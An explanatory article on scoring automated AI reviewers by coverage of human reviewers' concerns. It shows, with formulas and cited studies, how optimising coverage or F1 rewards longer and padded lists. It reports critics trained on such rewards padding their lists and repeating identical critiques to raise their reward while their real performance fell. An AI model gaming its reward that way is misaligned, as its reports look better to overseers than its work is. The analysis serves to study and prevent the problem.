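# Scoring automated reviewers on coverage of human concerns: over-generation and lost precision

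## What does it mean to score a reviewer on coverage of human concerns?

An automated reviewer is an AI system that reads a piece of work, such as a scientific paper, a change to a program or another model's answer, and lists what is wrong with it. Researchers often score such systems on coverage, the share of human reviewers' criticisms of the same work that the system also made. Coverage matters because a reviewer that misses what every expert notices is of little use. But a system can also raise its coverage by listing more problems, and at some point the additional problems take more of the reader's effort than they are worth. This is over-generation, and it lowers precision, the share of the listed problems that belong on the list.

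Automated paper reviewers already work at full scale. AAAI, a large AI research conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and its organisers attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A language model checked each paper in five stages for faults in its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for earlier literature. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews cost less than a dollar per paper, carried no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewer. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at identifying technical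 errors, but also more likely to overemphasise minor issues.

A code reviewer examines a smaller piece of work. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (2025) presents CoRAL, a system that takes code a programmer has submitted for review and writes a comment like one a colleague might leave, for instance that a function crashes when it receives an empty list. A system that does the same for code that another model wrote, or for any other model output, is called a critic.

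Nobody has a complete list of a paper's flaws, not even its human reviewers. But human reviews are available in bulk. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, publishes the reviews of both accepted and rejected submissions, and several Nature journals publish referee reports alongside the papers they accept. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the trade-off between expert judgment and comparison with human reviews. Asking experts to judge every generated review is the most direct test of its quality, but it is slow and expensive. Comparing generated reviews with existing human ones is fast and repeatable, but the result depends heavily on what the human reviewers happened to write. Early comparisons counted shared words and phrases. Because two reviewers can make the same point in different words, researchers began to compare the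 points themselves.

### The scoring procedure

The unit of comparison is the concern, one distinct criticism of one aspect of the work. The scorer begins by splitting the human reviews into concerns, now usually with a language model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 50 ICLR submissions and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. Its instructions to the splitting model require each item to make exactly one point, so the model breaks up a sentence that contains two criticisms and merges sentences that repeat one. The model also skips the summary of the paper, separates praise from criticism, and labels each criticism as essential, recommended or minor. Fichtl and colleagues left praise out of the score because a broad compliment matches too easily. On one paper, a single general strength from the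 Llama 4 Scout model matched six separate human remarks.

The automated review is also split into concerns, preferably under the same rules. A matcher, which may be a person or a model, then decides which concerns on the two lists are the same. Studies differ considerably in how strict this matching is. Fichtl and colleagues accept a pair only if both concerns make the same specific point about the paper, and tell the matcher to leave out doubtful pairs. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which trains a paper reviewer of the same name, also requires the machine's concern to be at least as specific as the reference. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) has a model rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1 and counts any pair rated 0.35 or higher, which lets in comments that only take a related angle on the same issue. Wu reports a mean coverage of 0.85, and Fichtl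 and colleagues report 0.52 for GPT-5 on ICLR papers. The two studies used different systems and papers, but some of the gap may come from the matcher.

Fichtl and colleagues recomputed coverage from the same lists of concerns, using matchers that need less computation than a language model. A matcher that compares numerical representations of sentence meaning gave 0.36, almost the same as the language model's 0.37, while one that compares words gave 0.13. The two methods with similar averages agreed much less on single papers (a correlation of 0.50) and on which concerns to pair. An average over many papers is therefore more robust than the score of any one review.

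The number of human concerns a reviewer covers needs a baseline for comparison. Fichtl and colleagues get one by holding out one human reviewer at a time and scoring that person against the others. Human coverage was 0.27 for ICLR and 0.14 for *Nature Communications*, so a third of the human concerns is a reasonable score for a machine. GPT-5 scored well above both baselines, but it also produced a median of 36 concerns per review, against 11 for a human, and most of its lead disappeared when Fichtl and colleagues corrected for length.

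### Coverage, precision and F1 in a worked example

Suppose the human reviewers of a paper raise ten concerns in total: two major, three moderate and five minor. An automated reviewer raises five. The matcher pairs three of these one-to-one with human concerns, covering both major concerns and one moderate one. An expert then reads the paper and checks all five machine concerns. The three matched concerns are valid. Of the two unmatched concerns, one is a real flaw that the human reviewers missed, and the other is based on a misread table.

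| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (recall) | human concerns with a match ÷ all human concerns | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30 |
| Severity-weighted coverage | total weight of human concerns with a match ÷ total weight of all human concerns | 8 ÷ 17 = 0.47 |
| Match precision | machine concerns with a match ÷ all machine concerns | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |
| Validity | machine concerns that are correct and worth raising ÷ all machine concerns | 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80 |
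| F1 | 2 × precision × coverage ÷ (precision + coverage) | 0.40 with match precision, 0.44 with validity |

The second row uses Wu's weights, which give a major concern 3 points, a moderate one 2 and a minor one 1. The ten human concerns total 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 points, and the three that the machine caught total 6 + 2 = 8. Weighted coverage is higher than plain coverage because the machine caught both major concerns and missed mostly minor ones.

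In this example, coverage and match precision divide the same count by different totals. The counts differ when several machine concerns match one human concern, which most scoring schemes allow. If two of the three matching machine concerns restated the same human concern, match precision would stay at 0.60 but coverage would drop to 0.20.

Match precision and validity differ in how they treat unmatched concerns, those that the machine raised and no human reviewer did. Match precision counts them all as mistakes, while validity requires a judge to read the work and decide. Wu calls any comment without a human match a "false alarm", which in the example would include both the overlooked flaw and the misread table. In the stricter sense, a false alarm is a concern that is wrong or not worth raising. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that an unmatched point is not necessarily incorrect, and they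 base their precision measure on validity. They count a concern if it is sound (its premises are correct) and substantive (it raises at least moderate doubt about a main claim of the paper or its central evidence). This is narrower than validity in general because it excludes even fair complaints about clarity or novelty. Ryu and colleagues use language models to judge each concern. On a sample of 226 review points, the model's verdicts correlated with those of human experts about as well as the experts' verdicts correlated with one another (0.62 against 0.60).

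F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. A reviewer with perfect coverage and a precision of 0.10 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18. Wu computes F1 from match precision, while Ryu and colleagues compute it from validity, so the same review can get two different F1 scores. Coverage can vary too. Ryu and colleagues count only sound and substantive concerns in the reference list, and they add concerns from a language model to the human ones to fill gaps.

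### The GPT-4 study of 2023

Much of this practice goes back to *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on 3,096 accepted papers from 15 Nature-family journals and 1,709 ICLR papers, some accepted and some not. All the papers dated from 2022 or later, after GPT-4's training data ended. The model received the first 6,500 tokens (word fragments) of each paper's text, without the figures, and wrote its feedback in a single pass.

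GPT-4 also did the scoring. It extracted the criticisms from the human and machine feedback, proposed matches, and graded each match from 5 to 10. Liang and colleagues kept only matches graded 7 or above, because weaker ones did not always agree with human judgment. When they checked the pipeline against human annotation, extraction reached an F1 of 0.97 and matching reached 0.82.

Liang and colleagues' main figure, the hit rate, is the share of GPT-4's comments that match a comment from one particular human reviewer. This is match precision against a single reviewer, not coverage. It was 30.85% for the Nature-family papers and 39.23% for ICLR. They computed the same rate between pairs of human reviewers, taking no more comments from the first human than GPT-4 had made on that paper, and got 28.58% and 35.25%. GPT-4 agreed with a human reviewer about as often as a second human did. When a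 match with any of the paper's reviewers counted, GPT-4's rate was 57.55% for Nature-family papers and 77.18% for ICLR.

Coverage was much lower. GPT-4 raised 11.39% of the concerns that a single Nature-family reviewer had raised, 20.67% of those that two reviewers shared, and 31.67% of those that three or more shared. The ICLR figures rose in the same way, from 15.39% to 39.33%. Liang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model tends to find the major issues, assuming that a problem several people notice is major. Such a problem might also just be easy to notice. The hit rate was higher for rejected ICLR papers (47.09%) than for those in the top acceptance category (30.63%), which fits either reading. The paper's abstract gives 43.80% for rejected papers, but the body gives that figure for pairs of human reviewers.

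Liang and colleagues tested whether boilerplate could explain all of this, since a request for more experiments suits nearly any paper. They shuffled the feedback, comparing the human reviews of one Nature-family paper with GPT-4's comments on another from the same journal and subject category. The hit rate fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. On ICLR, where the substitute paper came from the same year of the conference, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. This is convincing evidence that the matches depended on the particular paper, but it doesn't test whether the comments were correct.

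Reviewers with similar rates of overlap can also differ in what they tend to comment on. On ICLR papers, GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as human reviewers did, and on novelty about one-eleventh as often. *AI-assisted peer review*, a later review article, cites the overlap figures but cautions that they do not establish equivalent methodological judgment.

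In *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a dissertation, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 33.6% overlap on Nature-family papers and the June version reached 30.8%, while two open models, Llama 2 and Falcon, did significantly worse. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these percentages are dated, but the study's design is still useful. A score that separates strong models from weak ones is attractive to optimise.

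### Goodhart's law and three kinds of pressure

Liang and colleagues applied their measure to a general-purpose model that nobody had trained to score well on it. Goodhart's law becomes relevant once models are trained to do so. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The familiar wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For automated reviewers, the measure, or proxy, is coverage of human concerns. The goal is a review that tells an author or editor what is wrong with the work and is worth the time it takes to read. Coverage and usefulness go together as long as nobody optimizes for coverage, because finding what experts found takes some understanding of the work. Optimizing for coverage alone can separate them,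 since a concern that matches nothing doesn't lower the score.

The pressure is strongest when the score is used as a training reward. The model writes a review, a program computes the score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring reviews more likely. CoRAL is trained this way with a reward model, a second model that grades each comment. PaperCritic's reward is the F1 of validity and coverage, and Ryu and colleagues tested what each part contributes. When they removed the check that a concern rests on correct premises, the reward no longer penalized unsound criticism. Precision fell from 47.4% to 13.1%, while coverage rose slightly, from 51.4% to 53.0%.

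A developer can also use a score to search or select among outputs without changing the model. They might have the system write twenty reviews of one paper and keep the one with the highest score. A new paper has no human reviews yet, so the developer has to estimate the score, for example with a model trained to predict which concerns human reviewers would raise. The number and variety of the drafts limit how much selection can change the result. Selection can favour the longest list of concerns among the twenty reviews, but it cannot produce a longer one unless the search also combines parts of different reviews.

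Scoring on coverage can also encourage over-generation through a designer who tries several settings and keeps the one that scores best. Wu's tool gives a draft paper to a panel of AI reviewers, each with a different persona. Wu tested it on 20 computer-architecture submissions with panels of four, seven and ten, and mean coverage rose from 0.72 to 0.77 to 0.85. Between the panels of four and ten, the average number of comments per paper rose from 38 to 94, and the average number that matched no human concern rose from 9 to 29. Wu noticed this increase, described it as a tradeoff for better coverage, and fixed the panel at ten.

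## Why does a coverage score reward raising more issues?

Part of the rise in coverage that Wu saw with larger panels comes from the formula itself. Coverage is h/m, where m is the number of human concerns and h is the number of those that the automated reviewer matched. The human reviewers finish writing before the scoring begins, so m is fixed. If the machine adds a concern that matches a human concern nothing else on its list had matched, h goes up by one. Otherwise h stays the same, so adding concerns can't lower coverage. Weighting the human concerns by severity doesn't change this, because no concern has a negative weight.

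Information retrieval researchers have known this for decades. In *The Relationship between Recall and Precision*, Buckland and Gey (1994) point out that recall is cumulative, since retrieving more documents never removes those already found. Anyone can reach 100% recall by retrieving the whole database, but that defeats the purpose of searching. A paper reviewer has no finite database of objections to retrieve, but a language model can nearly always produce another one with very little effort.

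If a further concern has probability q of producing a new match, adding it raises expected coverage by q/m, which is positive for any q above zero. A reviewer scored on coverage alone therefore maximizes its expected score by listing every concern it can generate, including those that are almost certainly wrong.

### A reviewer with fifty candidate concerns

Suppose human reviewers raised ten concerns about a paper, and an automated reviewer can generate fifty. Five of these each have a 0.6 probability of producing a new hit, ten have a probability of 0.25 each, and the remaining 35 have a probability of 0.05 each. The matcher pairs concerns one-to-one. The automated reviewer ranks its concerns from most to least likely to produce a hit and can submit the top five, the top fifteen or all fifty.

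| Concerns listed | Expected hits | Expected unmatched concerns | Coverage | Match precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 7.25 | 42.75 | 0.725 | 0.145 | 0.24 |

The list of fifty scores clearly higher on coverage, but its last 35 concerns add only 1.75 hits, so the reader has to go through twenty more concerns for each additional hit. About 33 of those 35 match no human concern, and coverage would be 0.725 however good or bad they were.

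### The threshold for F1

F1 does penalise unmatched concerns, though less than one might expect. With n machine concerns and one-to-one matching, match precision is h/n and coverage is h/m. Their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2h / (n + m).

One further concern changes the expected score to 2(h + q) / (n + m + 1). This is higher than before when (h + q)(n + m) > h(n + m + 1), which reduces to

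q > h / (n + m).

Raising another concern increases a reviewer's expected F1 whenever the chance that it matches a human concern not already covered is more than half the reviewer's current F1.

In the example, F1 is 0.40 after the five strong candidates, so the threshold is 0.20. Each of the ten plausible candidates has only a 0.25 chance of matching a human concern, but that is above the threshold, and adding all ten raises F1 to 0.44. The threshold is then 0.22 and the long shots are far below it, so a reviewer that maximises F1 stops at fifteen concerns. On average, 9.5 of those fifteen match no human concern.

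*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves the general result for classifiers, programs that mark each item in a set as positive or negative. The result assumes that the classifier's probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the items it rates at 30% are positive. Such a classifier gets its best F1 by marking an item positive exactly when the item's probability is at least half of that best F1. Since F1 is never above 1, the threshold is never above 0.5. A reviewer that maximises F1 therefore never has to leave out a concern with more than a 50% chance of matching, and it will usually include many with less.

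The threshold is also lowest for the weakest reviewers. One with an F1 of 0.10 gains from raising any concern with more than a 5% chance of a match. The extreme case is a classifier that can't tell items apart and so gives them all the same probability. Lipton and colleagues proved that it maximises expected F1 by marking everything positive, however rare the positives are. Suppose the reviewer in the example had the same fifty candidates but couldn't tell which were strong. It would then give each one the average match probability, 0.145. Expected F1 would be 0.10 for five candidates picked at random, 0.17 for fifteen and 0.24 for all fifty, so F1 would reward the longest list, just as coverage does.

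The tradeoff is different for a reader. Suppose a matched concern is worth B to the reader and an unmatched one wastes effort worth C. A concern with probability q of matching is then worth including when qB > (1 − q)C, or q > C / (B + C). If B is four times C, the threshold is 0.2 and the list should have fifteen concerns. If B equals C, the threshold is 0.5 and the list should have only the five strong candidates. OpenAI has described a rule of this general kind for its code reviewer. Lipton and colleagues contrast such fixed thresholds with the one for F1, which depends on everything else in the set. In their example, a classifier should mark an item with a probability of 0.1 as positive if every other item is less likely, but not if it is in a large set where all the others have a probability of 0.5. Similarly, a doubtful concern can raise F1 on a paper where the reviewer has little else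 to offer and lower it on a paper where the reviewer does well, even if it takes the same time to read on both.

### Falling precision and a worse reviewer

In the table, match precision falls from 0.60 to 0.145 even though the reviewer has the same candidates in the same order each time. Buckland and Gey show that precision has to fall as a search expands if the search is consistently better than random selection. Such a search tends to put its best items first, so the later ones lower the average. Precision stays level or rises only if the new items are at least as good, on average, as the whole list so far. The reviewer that can't rank its candidates meets this condition, because its expected precision is 0.145 at every length. A steep fall in precision can therefore be a sign of good ranking, and a reader can recover the higher precision by reading only the top of the list. A developer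 can also choose the balance between precision and list length without retraining the model, as OpenAI did for its code critic CriticGPT with a search that favours longer critiques.

The claim that optimising for coverage makes the reviewer itself worse is separate, and the formulas do not imply it. It would mean, for instance, that training lowered the match probability of even the five strongest concerns from 0.6 to 0.4. Testing the claim requires comparing the model before and after training, ideally with lists of the same length.

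Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained critics to compare two answers to a question, write down what is wrong with them and then say which is better. Such critics are usually rewarded only for picking the right answer. Wang and colleagues found that critics often pick correctly for bad reasons, so they added a reward for making points similar to those people had made about the same answers.

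Before training, they tested several ways to measure that similarity on 49 critiques they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the matcher and every human point counted, recall classified 46 of the 49 correctly, F1 42 and precision 39. Recall was at least as accurate as F1 in all six combinations of matcher and extraction method. But those critiques had not been optimised for recall, and when they used recall as the training reward, the critic learned to write far too many critiques. Its reward went up while its performance on benchmarks went down.

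Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which held up better, but in long training runs the critic began to repeat identical critiques. Its similarity reward rose, while its reward for picking the right answer fell. With strict one-to-one matching, repeats would only lower F1, but many scoring schemes let several machine concerns match the same human one. If the reviewer with the five-concern list in the example states each of its three matching concerns five times, it has 15 matching concerns and two unmatched ones. Coverage is still 0.30, but match precision is 15/17, or 0.88, and F1 rises from 0.40 to 0.45, slightly above the score for the fifteen-concern list, even though the reviewer has found nothing new. Wang and colleagues responded to the repetition by instructing the matcher to check for repeated arguments first.

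These results support the claim that training on recall can damage a critic, since the benchmarks test its choice between two answers and don't count its critiques. But the evidence is thin, because Wang and colleagues describe both failures in a short appendix and give no figures for either. A critic might also still be able to spot flaws but choose badly because its own long list distracts it. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a milder case of over-generation in another field. A model that names emotions in its own words produced long strings of them, because the scoring rule didn't penalise synonyms and each extra word was another chance to match the reference. The researchers added length penalties because the answers were slow to produce and hard to read. There was no sign that the model had become worse at recognising emotions.

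### Which types of Goodhart failure apply?

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that several often occur together.

Regressional failure comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, choosing the highest score also means choosing a large error. The developer who keeps the best-scoring of twenty reviews gets one that is probably better than average, but also lucky in what the human reviewers happened to mention. Suppose average coverage is 0.50, the winner has 0.70, and luck accounts for half the variance. If quality and luck are both normally distributed, the winner's expected coverage against a new set of human reviewers is only 0.60. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it is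 fairly harmless because the winner still has the highest expected coverage, and noise alone gives no reason to prefer long lists.

Causal failure explains more of the over-generation. It occurs when someone acts on a correlation but bypasses its cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be both long and good. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, someone who reads a paper carefully finds more of its problems and so writes a longer review with higher coverage. A designer who instructs a model to list at least thirty concerns gets the length without the careful reading, and coverage still rises because the model has more chances to match human concerns. Wu's move from four AI reviewers to ten was partly this kind of intervention,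 since each reviewer had to return five to ten comments, but the additional reviewers also caught human concerns that the smaller panels had missed.

In extremal failure, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. In the table, coverage and F1 rise together between five and fifteen concerns, so anyone who had seen only lists of that length might take coverage for a safe substitute. By fifty concerns, coverage has risen but F1 has fallen. Manheim and Garrabrant trace one form of this failure to a simplified measure that omits something too small to notice under normal conditions. Coverage omits the reader's time in this way, since two unmatched concerns take little time to read and 43 take a great deal.

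Adversarial failure requires another party with its own goal. A company that sells a reviewing tool has a motive to lengthen its lists of concerns if it knows that customers compare tools by coverage. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. A coverage reward in training is somewhat like that bounty, but the model doesn't need to know about the score or intend to game it.

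The harm from over-generation depends on how much the reader loses from each unmatched concern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. In the example, suppose each hit is worth 4 points to the reader and each unmatched concern takes away 1. The lists of five, fifteen and fifty are then worth 10, 12.5 and −13.75 points, so the longest is worse than no review at all. If each unmatched concern takes away only about 0.2 points, the last 35 concerns roughly break even, so listing them is useless but not harmful.

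### When the argument fails

The case for listing everything assumes that the reviewer can add a concern without dropping another. If every list must have exactly K concerns, each new one has to replace an old one. With one-to-one matching, coverage is then K/m times match precision, so a reviewer can raise coverage only by raising precision. Fichtl and colleagues corrected for length this way, setting K for each paper to the average number of weaknesses per human reviewer and averaging the machine's coverage over all possible selections of K concerns from its list. This removes the reward for padding, but it also ignores the order of the list. With K at five, the short list in the example keeps its coverage of 0.30 and the list of fifty drops to 0.07, even though both start with the same five concerns. A fixed length also suits some papers better than others, since papers differ in how many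 flaws they have.

Long lists do less harm when a reviewer ranks its concerns well. Buckland and Gey call retrieval perfect when every relevant item comes before the first irrelevant one, so that precision stays at 1 until the search has found them all. A reviewer that ranked this well could cover every human concern without a false alarm, provided that it or the reader stopped in time. Any items it listed after that would neither raise nor lower its coverage score. Current systems are far from this. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) compared how often AI reviewers caught the concerns that proved decisive for rejected papers with how often they caught those that had been settled in discussion. One system built on Claude Opus caught 68% of the decisive concerns and 48% of the settled ones, while some others showed no gap or a reversed one. This is only indirect evidence about ranking,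 because it concerns which human points a system finds, not how it orders its own.

A better reviewer can also raise both coverage and precision. The trade-off applies when one system lists more or fewer of its candidates, and a different system may have a better curve. Buckland and Gey recommend searching in two stages, first broadly and then more carefully within the results. Suppose the reviewer in the example generates all fifty candidates and then checks them, removing 80% of those that match nothing and 10% of those that match. About 15 concerns remain, with a coverage of 0.65 and a match precision of 0.43, compared with 0.55 and 0.37 for the original list of fifteen.

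In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a system like this on 271 AI papers. They started from E3, an existing reviewer designed for high coverage, and compared two ways of using about three times as much computation. One version only generated more criticism. The other, EquiReview-R, first checked each existing concern against evidence in the paper, dropped or narrowed those that failed, and then searched for omissions. They measured coverage against a pool of issues that GPT-5.6 models had judged, not against human reviews. They also recorded major overcritique, the share of papers whose review kept a serious allegation that it should have dropped or narrowed.

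| System | Concerns per paper | Coverage | Major overcritique |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 17.6 | 95.4% | 15.5% |
| E3 with more generation | 21.9 | 96.1% | 17.3% |
| EquiReview-R | 12.9 | 95.1% | 8.1% |

Checking removed more than a quarter of the concerns and about half of the overcritique, and the loss of coverage was too small to distinguish from zero. Zhang and colleagues also compared papers in which they had inserted a flaw with matching papers that had none. EquiReview-R caught 95.8% of the inserted flaws and raised a false concern on 3.3% of the clean papers. The version that only generated more concerns caught 96.7% and raised false concerns on 10.8%, but it would still rank first on coverage alone.

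## What happens to precision when paper reviewers are made to cover more?

Zhang and colleagues started from a reviewer that already covered 95% of the known issues, so generating more concerns could add little coverage. Two other experiments from 2026 started with lower coverage and lengthened the list of concerns much further. Wu enlarged a panel of AI reviewers from four members to ten, and Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, had language models generate up to 512 concerns about a single paper. Coverage rose considerably in both experiments, but the additional human concerns took far more reading to find than the first ones, and match precision was a poor guide to how much reading was needed.

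### Wu's panels of four, seven and ten

Wu's tool picks its panel from a database of 200 AI reviewers. A language model wrote the database by combining ten subfields of computer architecture with twenty personas, each with its own focus, style and typical complaints. For each draft, the tool selects the reviewers whose keywords best match its content, without repeating a persona. The reviewers read the draft independently. The tool then groups similar comments and ranks the groups by how many reviewers contributed and how severe they rated the problem.

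The 20 papers were Wu's own past submissions to four leading conferences, some accepted and some rejected. Their human reviews contained 687 concerns, or about 34 per paper, so the 0.13 rise in coverage means the larger panel caught about 4.5 more human concerns per paper. The six additional reviewers wrote 56 more comments to achieve this. The table shows the calculation, which uses Wu's averages.

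| Panel | Comments per paper | Matched | Unmatched | Human concerns covered | Match precision | Human concerns covered per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four reviewers | 38 | 29 | 9 | 24.7 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| All ten | 94 | 65 | 29 | 29.2 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Added by the last six | 56 | 36 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

The panel of four made about 1.5 comments for each human concern it covered, while expanding the panel to ten added more than 12 comments for each additional concern covered. Match precision drops only from 0.76 to 0.69, because 36 of the 56 additional comments match a human concern, though mostly one that the smaller panel had already covered. The value in the last column, which counts each human concern only once, falls by half.

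Duplicates account for much of this. Wu's grouping step reduces the 94 comments to an average of 29 groups (the number of unmatched comments is also 29, by coincidence). A group contains comments from 2.4 reviewers on average, but the median is one, so a few complaints come from many reviewers and most of the others come from only one. The grouping is probably too coarse to give an exact count of distinct points, since the 29 groups cover about 29 human concerns and must also hold all the comments that match none.

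Giving AI reviewers different personas evidently doesn't stop them from repeating one another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that a panel of three AI reviewers produced 3.1 distinct issues per paper, compared with 11.5 for a panel of three humans.

Wu had reasons to settle on the panel of ten. Coverage rose more between seven and ten reviewers (0.08) than between four and seven (0.05), so it showed no sign of levelling off. Wu also found that, of the 111 human concerns the panel of ten missed, 92 involved an angle that no reviewer on the panel covered. In only 19 cases had a suitable reviewer read the draft without raising the concern. A designer who wants better coverage would naturally respond by adding reviewers.

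The ranking reduces the author's reading burden somewhat. One who reads only the top ten groups sees 56% of the human concerns that the panel caught, compared with 28% for ten groups picked at random.

The number of unmatched comments also varied widely between papers, from 4 to 54. Three of the four papers with a match precision below 0.5 had above-median coverage. Wu acknowledges that some unmatched comments may be real problems that nobody wrote down.

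Two features of the scoring make coverage look higher than it would under a stricter test. First, the threshold for a match is generous. Wu labels hits with a similarity below 0.65 "partial", and judging by the reported spread of scores, between a quarter and a half of the 576 hits were partial. Without them, coverage for the panel of ten would be somewhere between 0.42 and 0.63. Second, Claude Opus 4.7 served as both reviewer and matcher in the main results, although Wu writes that using different models for the two jobs avoids bias.

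### Stronger models and better instructions

A stronger model may not restore the lost precision. Wu compared three Claude models in panels of ten. Opus 4.7 had the highest coverage, at 0.85, followed by Haiku 4.5 at 0.83 and Sonnet 4.6 at 0.77, while match precision stayed between 0.63 and 0.69 for all three. Wu concludes that a stronger model increases both matched and unmatched comments. This is not a clean test of model strength, since Haiku is the smallest of the three and still had higher coverage than Sonnet. A stronger model might also raise more valid concerns that the human reviewers missed, which would lower its match precision.

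Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, avoided that problem by planting errors in 30 recent papers and also running each reviewer on clean copies. They counted a criticism of a clean copy as false only if a further check found it clearly wrong. They then replaced a one-sentence request for a referee report with detailed instructions on what to check. On astrophysics papers, the share of planted errors that Opus 4.7 found rose from 37% to 53%, and the share of its criticisms that were false rose from 1.0% to 5.2%.

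The same change worked better for Claude Code, an agent that runs the same model and can also execute programs. Its detection rate rose from 29% to 61%, and its share of false criticisms fell. The detailed instructions led it to write scripts to check the numbers, whereas with the short request it had only read the paper and replied. But on machine-learning papers, the instructions raised the false share for all three models that worked without tools, though most systems stayed below 10%. Finding more errors doesn't have to bring more false alarms, at least for errors that a reviewer can verify.

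### Specialised agents in MARG

The question of list length had come up before with multi-agent reviewers. *MARG* (D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built from many copies of GPT-4. The model could not take in a whole paper at once, so each worker agent held one part of the text and a leader agent questioned the workers. Three such groups reviewed the paper, one for its experiments, one for clarity and one for novelty and impact. A final step rewrote or deleted each comment.

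D'Arcy and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers and matched its comments against each human review separately. They counted a match only if the system's comment was at least as specific as the human one.

| Reviewer | Comments per paper | Coverage | Match precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the method of Liang and colleagues | 4.0 | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 19.7 | 7.4% | 1.4% |
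| MARG | 19.8 | 15.8% | 4.4% |
| Human reviewer | 4.7 | 9.4% | 12.0% |

MARG had the highest coverage but less than half the match precision of the four-comment list. Its coverage did not come from length alone. The simple prompt produced as many comments as MARG but covered less than the four-comment list, because generic remarks failed the specificity requirement.

MARG's three groups also repeated one another very little. Separately they covered 4.4%, 3.3% and 8.9% of the human comments, which adds up to 16.6%, and together they covered 15.8%. They probably overlapped less than Wu's personas because each group had a different subject, while each persona wrote a full review. MARG's final step, which revises the comments, improved both coverage and precision. Without it, the system wrote 18.3 comments, with a coverage of 11.9% and a match precision of 3.3%.

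D'Arcy and colleagues argued that coverage was the most important of their measures because a person can easily recognise and ignore a bad comment. In their study, nine researchers rated reviews of papers they had submitted to the system. The average MARG review had 3.7 good comments, 5.3 neutral ones and 8.1 bad ones, and six of the nine researchers found it "way too long". Reviews from Liang and colleagues' method averaged 0.3 good comments out of 3.9.

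By these ratings, 22% of MARG's comments were good, compared with 8% for the shorter list, even though the shorter list had more than twice the match precision. The difference in ratings was not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that MARG's lower match precision meant worse comments. Readers objected to how much they had to read to find fewer than four useful comments.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) put their automated reviewer online and collected users' votes on its comments. Likes outnumbered dislikes by 1.44 to 1, and users who disliked a comment mostly called it a false positive or a minor nitpick.

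### Removing duplicates and refilling the list

Parsa and Rezaei addressed duplication directly. Their tool is for authors who want criticism before they submit, so it generates a broad pool of concerns and then reduces it to a short report. They collected 10,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 and recovered the version reviewers had seen for 3,398 of them. The main comparison uses ten of these papers, whose human reviews contained 178 distinct issues after manual correction.

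The model DeepSeek V4 Flash generated 512 concerns for each paper with each of two methods. In independent sampling, the model answered many separate requests under different personas, and the tool kept repeated concerns. In the other method, the tool rejected any concern too similar to one it had already accepted, gave the model a list of subjects to avoid, and continued until it had 512 concerns.

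| | Independent sampling | Removing duplicates and refilling |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns kept, ten papers | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Human issues covered | 80 of 178 | 140 of 178 |
| Coverage | 0.449 | 0.787 |
| Match precision | 0.247 | 0.204 |
| Requests to the model | 525 | 1,905 |
| Tokens | 18.7 million | 96.6 million |

Refilling the list raised coverage by three quarters without making it longer. Match precision fell, but the decline is misleading. Under independent sampling, 1,265 concerns matched a human issue but covered only 80 issues, about 16 concerns per issue. After refilling, roughly 1,040 concerns matched and covered 140 issues. The independently sampled list had higher match precision because it repeated common complaints, and a reader would learn less from it. Parsa and Rezaei counted only 656 distinct concerns among its 5,120.

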